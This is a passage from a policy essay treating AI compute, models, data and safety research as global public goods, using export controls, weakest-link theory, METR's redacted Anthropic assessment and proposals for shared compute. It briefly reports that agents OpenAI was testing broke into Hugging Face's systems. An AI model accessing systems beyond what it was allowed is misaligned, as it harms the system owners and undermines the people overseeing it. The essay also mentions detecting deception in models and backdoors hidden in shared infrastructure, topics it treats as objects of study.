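These prices, however, are for a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds steep falls, but attributes much of the progress on benchmarks to the use of more expensive models. Users who want the newest model may therefore not pay less each year, even though the price of last year's quality falls. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A low price for correct answers in chemistry also does not guarantee cheap and reliable answers for a patient who writes in Wolof.

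People also need a device, and AI has made devices more expensive because data centres and phones use the same kinds of memory chips. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm IDC, according to which supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million smartphones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, and sees no relief before the second half of 2028.

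The poorest buyers are the worst affected. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith of IDC (2026) write in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that memory costs had risen by more than 300 per cent in a year. Shipments of phones costing less than $100 fell by almost 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC expected sales in emerging markets to drop by over 20 per cent that year. A farmer who can afford AI's answers might therefore still be unable to afford the phone needed to get them.

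Not all hardware was scarce in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, which would help anyone renting processors.

Falling prices help people who use models much more than people who build them. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier language models is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a frontier training run costs $400 million today, one in two years would cost $4.9 billion. Over the same period, using a model of fixed quality would become 169 times cheaper. Even a large Chinese company has trouble keeping up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

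On this evidence, the price argument is strong against long subsidies for ordinary access to models. It is much weaker against paying for local testing or recordings of small languages, since few companies sell either. It also does not address the needs of a government that wants to train a frontier model, but a UN fund of the proposed size could not pay for that anyway.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

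A government that can afford a foreign model may still not want to rely on it. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, the United States had nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, China had 15 per cent and Europe had 5 per cent. Countries that use American or Chinese systems accept that someone else can cut off their access, that the protection of their data depends on foreign law and that foreign designers shape the models' output. Countries that hold back for these reasons risk falling behind, which the essay presents as the greater danger.

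A shared international computing centre would not necessarily solve the problem, because a ministry that ran its tax system on a machine abroad would depend on the host government, whoever had paid for it. The host could cut the connection in a dispute, much as some governments already use export controls to keep chips from rivals. Blomquist and colleagues report that states are particularly reluctant to accept governance from above the national level, and that they quarrel over how to distribute funds and check that others comply.

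The force of this objection depends on what countries share. The essay compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries can train a model together and then each run a copy on their own machines, where nobody else can withdraw it. Federated learning could also let countries train a model together without handing over their data, and GENCI, the French high-performance computing agency, is working on it with the University of Bristol.

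A copy of a model does not make a country independent for long, though. If the model falls behind after a year and the government cannot train a successor, the country has to wait for others to publish one.

### What the critics would do instead

The critics prefer different arrangements, and each would provide something that global provision would not.

| Alternative | What it would add | Whom it would leave out |
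|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Someone to hold liable when a model causes harm | People in countries that cannot enforce rules against foreign companies |
| Rights or reparative transfers | Help that does not depend on the payer's self-interest | People who would gain from shared research but have no claim to compensation |
| Commercial supply | Immediate access, with regular upgrades | People without money or devices, and speakers of small languages |
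| National programmes | Machines under a country's own laws | Countries that cannot afford them |
| Coalitions of middle powers | Scale, with control shared among members | Non-members, especially poor ones |

Duties work best for governments with large markets. The European Union can threaten to keep a company out of a market it badly wants, but the same threat from Malawi would be less effective. Malawians would still benefit if European pressure led the company to repair its model for everybody, but that pressure would not help them with a fault that appeared only in Chichewa. Duties on the original developer may also fail to protect people from an open model that somebody else has altered.

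Transfers could include rule changes as well as money. India and South Africa proposed waiving intellectual property protection for COVID-19 technologies, and a comparable measure for AI might oblige companies to license their models cheaply in poor countries. Reparations would be harder to calculate for AI than for climate change, because governments can estimate each country's past emissions, but no similar record exists of who gained from AI at whose expense. A right to fair treatment by automated systems avoids that calculation, but it needs a court or regulator able to enforce it.

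The experience of COVAX gives some support to the case for commercial supply, since many poor countries did better buying vaccines on the open market than waiting for the pooled supply. But the vaccines they could buy were usually second best. Commercial suppliers of AI might likewise sell poor countries older models that nobody had tested in their languages.

National programmes can help some people whom a fund for poor countries would not reach. According to the OECD essay, university researchers often lack computing power even in countries with plenty of it, because private laboratories own most of the machines. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics chips, and the European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. Most governments cannot afford such programmes, and several countries may each pay for the same work.

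### Middle powers as a club

Under the remaining proposal, countries other than the United States and China would build advanced models together. If they kept the models to themselves, the models would be a club good, which many can use at once but outsiders need permission to use. Members would share the cost of training and run their own copies.

Suppose ten countries pay $100 million each to train a $1 billion model. If they publish it, an eleventh country can have it for nothing, and every member may wish it had stayed out. If they keep it within their club, the eleventh has to pay to join. Its contribution would lower each share to about $91 million, so the members have a reason to admit any country that can pay, but no such reason to admit a poor country such as Malawi. They could give Malawi a copy at almost no cost, as long as it did not pass the copy on to richer outsiders. Giving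 it time on the club's processors would cost more.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* recommends that members share costs and benefits through funding, contributions in kind and licensing, which would allow a closed club. It uses CERN and Airbus as precedents. As evidence of the available talent, it reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. This count overstates the talent available to a coalition because it includes people who were born in those countries but work in California.

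In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose an "Airbus for AI" that would publish its models. They begin with Apertus, an open Swiss language model. An international coalition pooled computing power to offer it for free, so a user's question might go to a machine in Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Norway or Australia. Taylor and Tan want middle powers to go further and set up a joint public-private laboratory to train base models that others could adapt. Apertus is only modest evidence that this would work, since sharing the computing needed to answer questions is much easier than agreeing to pay for a frontier training run.

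Taylor and Tan's version would exclude outsiders from decisions but not from the models, so the club's members would pay for something close to a global public good. They calculate that participating national laboratories, universities and companies could move up to 70 per cent of their spending on initial training to specialised models and distribution. But free riding would return, because a company in a country that had paid nothing could build on the same open models and save just as much. Members would need some other reason to join, such as a say in which languages the laboratory covers first.

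Either kind of coalition would also have to keep paying for new models. If frontier training costs continue to grow 3.5-fold a year, each member's share would rise from $100 million to $350 million for the next year's model, and some members might leave.

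## How far each good passes the tests, and whose contribution counts

Countries that train a model together share the model, which any number of them can copy, and the machines, which only a limited number can use at once. The UN Advisory Body's proposed fund would pay for a similar mix, so it makes sense to apply the textbook tests to each component separately.

| Component | Rival? | Excludable? | Class | Reason |
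|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Private good | Two jobs cannot use the same processor time, and the owner can refuse anyone an account |
| Trained officials | Yes | Yes | Private good | A week spent on one audit is not available for another, and the employer decides which audits to do |
| Open-weight models | No | Not after release | Public good | Copies cost almost nothing, and the developer cannot recall them |
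| Datasets | No | Until someone publishes them | Club good, or public good if published | Many teams can train on the same recordings, but the holder can keep them behind a contract |
| Evaluation suites | No, unless developers train on the questions | Until someone publishes them | Club good if regulators keep the questions secret, public good if they publish | Copying does no harm, but a leak can make the scores meaningless |
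| Regulatory templates | No | Not after publication | Public good | Any ministry can copy the text, though adapting it takes staff |
| Published safety findings | No | No | Public good | One developer's use of a technique leaves it intact for others |
| Unpublished safety findings | No | Yes | Club good | Sharing would not use the finding up, but a laboratory can keep it secret |

The table lists officials among private goods, even though they work for the public, because it classifies their time and not the wider effects of their work.

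### One cluster and 50 research groups

Suppose a regional centre has a cluster of 1,000 AI chips, which yields 8.76 million chip-hours a year if it never stops. Fifty research groups apply to use it, and each needs 300,000 chip-hours to train a model for its own language, or 15 million in total. The centre can serve only 29 of the groups in full, so granting one request means refusing another.

All 50 groups, however, can download the same suite of safety tests, and each gets an equally good copy. Running the tests takes some processor time, but if each group needs 200 chip-hours, the 50 groups will use 10,000 in total, about a thousandth of what the cluster provides in a year.

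How rival the cluster is depends on demand. Twenty groups would need only 6 million chip-hours, so the centre could accept them all, and one more group would not delay the others.

Lovén describes foundation models and the compute used to train them as "rival in production, non-rival in inference" (inference is running a finished model). That is right about the weights, but inference also uses processors. If a model that took 300,000 chip-hours to train has ten million users, and each needs a tenth of a chip-hour a year, serving them takes a million chip-hours a year. A government that gets a model for free may still have to pay a lot to run it.

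### Export controls

A cluster's owner can exclude individual users, and governments can exclude whole countries. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies had been renting such chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users.

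The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert the chips. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get a licence, and data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers.

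An hour of processor time is therefore excludable even when the user and the chip are on different continents. The founders of a shared regional computing centre in Brazil might want to open it to the whole world, but they would need an American licence to buy the best chips and could not rent large blocks of time on them to just anyone.

Exclusion is never complete. More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a chip analysis firm's data summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. Chips are still excludable even though some people get them illegally, just as cars are even though some are stolen. The illegal trade instead suggests that exclusion is expensive and needs officials to enforce it.

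China's draft export controls would restrict a different part of the infrastructure. In October 2026 the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. They would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A ministry in Kenya could therefore query a Chinese model over the internet, but the developer might need permission to install the same model on the ministry's own servers.

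The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so a government that wants to keep one from foreigners has to act beforehand. China has begun to oversee models before their release. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A fund could keep any Chinese open models already in its repository but could not count on getting their successors.

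### Can infrastructure be both public and private?

Blomquist and colleagues call compute rival and excludable, and the cluster and the export controls support this. However, the researchers also list development infrastructure as a public good in the same paper.

Their own solution to the conflict is to separate a core good from the tools that supply it, which may be rival or excludable. In their entry on infrastructure, the core good is "Equitable AI development capacity", which means roughly that every country can build AI for its own needs. Processors and engineers are among the tools. This distinction removes the conflict, but it is open to Long and Woolley's complaint that almost anything can be a means to some public good.

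Kaul's policy-based definition goes further by allowing a tool to become public once somebody decides to open it to everyone. The UN Development Programme's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024) similarly states that what counts as a global public good is "often a matter of choice".

Time on the cluster would still be rival even if the centre excluded none of the groups. If the centre admits all 50 and divides the time equally, each gets 175,200 chip-hours, a little over half of what it needs, and a fifty-first group would cut each share to about 171,800. To give all 50 groups what they asked for, somebody would have to buy another 713 chips, and more whenever demand grew.

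Common software standards that let a team move its work between clusters might be a cheaper way to make part of the infrastructure public. Civil aviation relies on similar shared rules. In *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, Kaul and colleagues treat international civil aviation as a global public good because planes can cross the world quickly and safely only if countries harmonise their services and infrastructure. Any number of airports can follow the same rules, though two planes cannot land on one runway at the same moment. The software standards would be like those rules, and each cluster would be like a runway.

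### Total, best and worst effort

Even when a good passes both tests, it may not need a contribution from every country. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists usually added up what each person contributed to find how much of a public good was available. Hirshleifer, an American economist, described two other rules. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n countries, and X is the amount of the good they all enjoy, the three rules are:

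- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂, … xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, … xₙ

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* recounts Hirshleifer's classic example of a weakest link, an island protected by dykes. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are.

Suppose four countries put 8, 6, 5 and 1 units of effort into making AI safer. The table shows how much safety they all get under each rule, and how much they would get if one of them added one unit of effort.

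| Rule | Now | Country at 8 adds one | Country at 6 adds one | Country at 5 adds one | Country at 1 adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 20 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Best shot | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under summation, a donor should pay for the extra unit wherever it is cheapest. Under the best-shot rule, the donor should support the leader, because the country at 6 would have to add three units to make any difference. Under the weakest-link rule, the donor should support the country at 1, since adding four units there would raise the level for everyone by four. Two countries would then be tied at 5, and the donor would have to help both to raise the level further.

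Barrett, an economist, applied the same distinctions to relations between states in the 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, with separate chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. The research group AI Impacts includes a summary table from the book in a blog post (2016). Defending the earth from an asteroid is a single best effort, because it takes only one capable country or coalition. Barrett adds two types that do not depend on how much anybody contributes: mutual restraint, where countries have to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they have to do the same thing, such as building oil tankers to one standard.

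Coordination is the easiest of these to organise. According to Barrett's table, it needs no cost sharing and little enforcement, though enough countries have to take part. A common form for reporting AI incidents would fit this description, because each country that adopts it can read the others' reports without translating between systems.

### Who has a reason to contribute

Hirshleifer concluded that people supply too little of a public good under all three rules, but that the shortfall tends to be smaller for weakest-link goods and larger for best-shot goods. A resident who neglects one stretch of dyke floods everyone, themselves included, so nobody can rely on the neighbours' work. When only the best effort counts, everyone else can leave the work to one contributor. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested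 this in experiments where participants contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

Countries may not look after weakest-link goods unaided. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, studies computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of several people. It shows that under the weakest-link rule, if everyone has the same costs and benefits, the best voluntary outcome is also the best outcome for the group, however large it is. But other outcomes are possible, because you have no reason to build a dyke if nobody else does.

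The result also changes when costs differ, because the participant with the least to gain relative to its cost then sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a participant with very high costs. The UN's 193 member states differ greatly in wealth and expertise, so this discouraging case is the relevant one.

Suppose one more unit of effort costs the country at level 1 10 units of money and is worth 4 to each of the four countries. That country will not pay 10 to gain 4. But the other three gain 12 in total, so they could pay the full 10 and still be better off by 2. Under the best-shot rule, they would gain nothing from the same payment.

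Most real cases lie between the extremes. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the ends of a range that includes "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others also count. Suppose safety is halfway between the lowest of the four countries' efforts (1) and their average (5), which makes it 3. One more unit from the country at 1 would raise safety by 0.625, and one from any of the others would raise it by 0.125. Money would still do the most good in the poorest country, but only five times as much as in the others. Institutions can also help with such goods. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that, for weaker-link goods, countries can make arrangements that need no outside enforcer and leave them better off than acting separately would.

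### Is governance capacity a weakest-link good?

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a weakest-link approach to AI would mean giving every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI a basic ability to monitor it, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. But they also observe that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. The weakest-link rule may still apply, but only among the countries where the harm can start. If the countries at 8 and 6 host all the frontier developers, the weaker regulator limits the world's protection from a badly tested frontier model to 6, and training officials in the country at 1 would not raise it.

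Chip smuggling is one harm that could start in many countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the Associated Press, Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through it to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is also investigating whether anyone re-exported chips.

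This case only partly resembles a weak link, in which goods leave through whichever country checks least. Singapore and Malaysia both have regulators, and both could investigate. Some of the alleged failure was in Washington, where the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of restricting exports to Megaspeed too late. The case is also partly about conflicting laws and interests. More training for Malaysian officials would not settle how far Malaysia should enforce American policy, and a Chinese laboratory that got the chips would not consider itself harmed.

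The controls still had some effect despite the leak. AsiaOne reports that American controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. Under a strict weakest-link rule, a single open route would have made the controls useless. On this evidence, enforcement against smuggling is closer to a weaker-link good, because strict checks in most countries achieve something even if others are lax.

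Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with lighter rules, but they name no company that has done so. The fear is more reasonable for small operations, such as voice-cloning services, than for a frontier laboratory, which would have to move its staff and find a huge supply of electricity and processors.

Documented cases of weak AI regulation in a poor country harming people abroad are hard to find. One of the best-documented harms of 2026 began in a rich country, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The lack of documented cases from poor countries does not prove that they are rare, because a state without inspectors may never learn that a fraud ring operates on its territory, and the ring's victims abroad may not know where the calls came from.

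Governance capacity is in any case several goods, and they don't all follow the same rule.

| Task | Closest rule | Where more effort would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Devising a new way to test models | Best shot | The leading team |
| Checking frontier models before release | Weakest link among host countries | The less capable of the host regulators |
| Stopping fraud services from moving abroad | Weaker link | Countries with good connections and little enforcement |
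| Learning how often systems fail | Summation | Countries that use AI widely but report few incidents |
| Agreeing on a reporting form | Coordination | Countries whose agreement would persuade others to adopt it |

Where a task does resemble a weakest link, a minimum standard is likely to be more useful than a penalty for any failure. Varian finds that strict liability, under which people pay for failures they cause however careful they were, does not generally produce the right effort in such cases. A negligence rule can, because people pay only if they fell below a set standard of care. No court could impose such a rule on governments in the same way, but with a published standard, each regulator would at least know what the others expect of it.

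### Is safety research a best-shot good?

Safety research is arguably a best-shot good because a method needs to be invented only once. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in robustness and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as best-shot goods, and recommend concentrating resources on key technical problems. AI Impacts likewise treated the technical side of making a superintelligent system safe as a single-best-effort problem, assuming that governments would lead the development of such a system.

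The post is more hopeful about such goods than Hirshleifer, because it expects some government to find the work worth doing alone. As with the incident manual, which view is right depends on whether any single country values the method at more than its full cost. AI Impacts also thought a race could undermine this hope by leading governments to put speed before safety. Avoiding a race requires mutual restraint, which one country's discovery cannot replace.

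A country may also end up supplying a good that another could supply more cheaply. In Varian's model, the participant with the most to gain relative to cost supplies the good. For example, a government that is very worried about AI but has no frontier laboratory might fund research that a leading developer could do for half the price.

Backing only the current leader would be a mistake, though, because nobody knows in advance who will succeed. Suppose each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a way to detect deception in models. With five teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent, and a sixth would add about six percentage points. Although only the best result counts in the end, less promising teams still raise the chance of success.

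Much safety knowledge also builds up from small pieces, so its supply is closer to summation. Someone who read only the single best of the many works cited in the International AI Safety Report would know very little.

Adopting a discovery is a separate problem from making it. Suppose four developers have equally popular models with the same fault, and three adopt a fix. The fourth developer's users remain exposed, which resembles summation because each adoption protects one more group of users. But if the fault lets an attacker turn any unrepaired model against people who have never used it, the attacker will choose the fourth model, and adoption becomes a weakest-link problem. A best-shot discovery may therefore do little good until a regulator makes the last developer adopt it.

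### Evidence that would decide

The American chip rule is a test of how enforcement works. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and within about two weeks the analysts had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, AIAIAI.FYI reports. If most of that business reappears in countries where officials check less, enforcement is close to a weakest-link good; if it does not, partial coverage works. The analysts think that Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and run the finished models abroad. That would fit neither result neatly, because the laboratories would have found a substitute at home rather than a gap in another country's enforcement.

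For governance more generally, researchers need an incident register that records where the developer was based, where the system ran and where the victims lived. They would also have to judge whether a competent regulator in any of those places could have prevented the harm. If most cross-border incidents began in countries with little oversight, the weakest-link case for funding regulators everywhere would be strong. If they mostly began with a few American and Chinese companies, the same money would protect more people if it were spent on inspecting those companies. The register would have to accept reports from victims' countries, because otherwise it would miss incidents that began where no one monitors AI systems.

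A study could trace each safety technique that leading developers now use back to its source. If most techniques each came from one or two papers, it would make sense to concentrate funding on a few strong teams. If each grew out of dozens of small improvements, the total amount of research would matter more. The study could also record how long each developer took to adopt a technique after its publication. Long delays would mean that the main problem was slow adoption rather than a lack of discoveries, and a grant to the best laboratory would not fix that.

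## Whether wider access to infrastructure makes AI safer

Giving more people compute, models and data lets more of them check AI systems for faults, but it also lets more of them build or misuse such systems. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes both benefits and risks. Academics and small laboratories that can study a model may find flaws its developer missed, and developers in more countries can serve needs that a few companies overlook. But malicious users can modify a model once they have it, and faster progress leaves governments less time to prepare for the consequences.

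Wider access may also bring more countries into rule-making, because officials who have tested and adapted models can better judge proposed rules. But Seger and colleagues distinguish access to AI from a say in decisions about it. People who gain a say may decide to restrict access to some systems.

### Small clusters and frontier clusters

The effect on safety depends on how much compute people get. Suppose a frontier training run occupies 100,000 AI chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. A regional centre with 1,000 chips would need almost 25 years to finish it, even if it ran nothing else.

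A centre of this size would therefore add testers but not frontier developers. Universities already use public supercomputers, yet Epoch AI identified no notable AI model from academia in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

Misuse is a more serious worry at this scale, since removing the safeguards from an open model takes far less compute than training one. But a criminal can rent that much compute from a commercial supplier, so a public centre that checks its applicants would add little to the danger. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends exempting small-scale compute from controls, but acknowledges that some specialised models need little compute and can still be dangerous. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could use to find new toxins.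 A centre should therefore ask what a project is for as well as how many chip-hours it needs.

Sharing frontier-scale compute would make the few companies that have it now less dominant. This matters because controls on compute can concentrate power, as Sastry and colleagues warn. But sharing could also add a developer capable of causing a disaster. If each frontier developer had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be 7.8 per cent with four developers and 9.6 per cent with five. The risk could rise further if competition from the newcomer led the others to shorten their testing.

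A joint project might also replace national ones. If three countries had each planned to build a frontier model but built one together instead, there would be two fewer developers.

### Safety research that also improves AI

A fund could try to avoid the danger by supplying large amounts of compute only for safety research, but some safety research also makes AI more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but also makes it a better product.

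Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". It runs in the other direction too, because some safety measures only work with advanced AI. They list five kinds of work that developers can clearly separate from improving capabilities:

- monitoring tools that detect harmful content or discrimination;
- protocols for testing whether a system is safe;
- organisational measures, such as plans for responding to incidents;
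- tools for auditing AI systems and explaining what they do;
- basic safety features, such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls.

They regard four other kinds of safety research as closely tied to capabilities: alignment research (making AI pursue the goals people intend) that requires an advanced understanding of AI, evaluations that rely on sophisticated AI reasoning, reliability improvements that also raise performance, and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided).

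The boundary is uncertain even within their paper. They use interpretability as their example of research that might enable riskier applications, but later include interpretability tools in the safety work that developers can credibly separate from capabilities.

Much of the separable work needs skilled people and modest compute, whereas the entangled work more often needs the most capable models. For safety, this favours small shared clusters over frontier-scale grants. Large grants would also encourage what Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability research as safety research. A funder would have trouble detecting this. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

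Publishing findings instead of lending machines does not avoid the problem, because competitors can use the findings too. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of rival states cooperating on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up with another, or reveal secrets, for instance through tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons. It may also let a partner hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure.

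Shared protocols and methods of verification may be the most suitable areas for cooperation. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up research at the American developer Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

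According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw data on training compute, scores for unreleased models and various forecasts, and interviewed staff. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

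A regulator would want such evidence to judge how much time it has to prepare, but a competitor could use it to speed up its own research, which would leave the regulator with less time. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave each reason. However, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

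The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the chair, replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions, but considers them acceptable in exchange for getting the report at all.

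Anyone can now read METR's conclusions, which makes them a public good. The evidence behind them is closer to a club good, since only METR and Anthropic have access to it. A government could not reproduce that evidence by buying processors, because the data come from inside Anthropic.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive safety knowledge through trusted intermediaries or by selective disclosure. METR acted as an intermediary for Anthropic, and its access seems to have been useful. METR drew on a private version of the company's risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Byrne is asking for selective disclosure. If Anthropic agreed, British members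 of parliament could check METR's reasoning, but a regulator in Nairobi would still have to rely on someone else's assessment.

### Keeping control of shared compute

Funders can attach safety conditions to the compute they provide. A regional centre might require every group to run a common set of tests before releasing a model, and to report any serious faults. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to computing resources or AI technology could also be a reward for countries that join an international safety regime. They point to aviation, where states keep out flights from countries that lack international certification.

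The recipient would have to follow rules it may not have helped write, and it could lose its compute over an unrelated dispute with the funder. The countries that most need the compute would be the least able to refuse these terms.

Another option is to host the compute or the model and let people use it over the internet, instead of sending them hardware or weights. The host can watch for dangerous uses and stop them. Hosting is safer than letting approved users download a model. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to selected researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. Users of a hosted model have no copy to leak, though someone might still steal the weights from the host.

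Users of a hosted model risk being cut off, and the host decides how closely they may examine it. A team in Dakar could discover that a hosted model gives dangerous advice in Wolof and still have to ask the host to fix it. For small models, one compromise is for the host to provide only the machines and let each group move its finished model to its own computers.

Ho and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement, the Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly buy or develop advanced AI and supply it on fair terms to countries that the market serves badly. The proposal is modeled partly on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose usual supply of reactor fuel fails.

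They give several reasons why the Collaborative might make AI safer:

- Membership could be a reward for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI.
- A neutral coalition with advanced AI could calm a race between states, because falling behind would matter less to each of them.
- Its experts could study threats early and use its models to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

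But a model capable of that protective work could do exceptional harm if misused. Ho and colleagues would therefore restrict the movement of the model's weights, and might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. A member could vote on how the Collaborative was run without having a copy of its best model, and might lose access altogether if it left. They are unsure whether the Collaborative could be both powerful enough to matter and secure enough to be safe. They also doubt that access alone would do much for countries without the necessary education and infrastructure.

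All these controls work only for a time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a level of performance that costs $400 million to reach today would cost $4 million in four years, and many groups could then afford to reach it without needing anyone's permission.

### Safety research on public compute so far

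There is little direct evidence on whether publicly provided compute has made AI safer. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, and in September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent version. The pilot shows that a public programme can reach many people, but the figure of 900 does not separate safety research from other work or count the faults found.

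Research on compute and scientific output is only indirectly relevant to safety, since citations are a poor measure of accidents prevented. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. It found that more compute went with more citations, but this does not prove that compute improved the research, since successful groups may attract more of it. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers from leading conferences on language processing.

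The economist Gan models what extra compute for safety might achieve at a single frontier laboratory. In a scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving some compute from customers to safety research, much of it early, lowers the chance to 51 per cent. Gan assumes both the starting figure and the effect of safety research, so the result illustrates how much the shift could reduce the risk but does not show that it would.

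A public programme could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by holding a lottery when more safety teams qualify than it can serve. Researchers could then compare how many serious faults the winners and losers found over the next two years, and how many of their fixes developers adopted. They would also need to record any misuse, and how often developers used the winners' findings to make models more capable. One centre with 50 applicants would probably be too small to detect a modest effect, so several centres would have to pool their results.

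A lottery would not work for frontier-scale compute because there would be too few projects to compare. But analysts could check whether countries that joined a shared project cancelled their own, and whether existing developers spent less time testing their models after the shared project began. If countries cancelled their own projects and testing times held steady, there would be much less reason to fear that sharing speeds up the race.

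## Whether collective provision can be paid for and delivered

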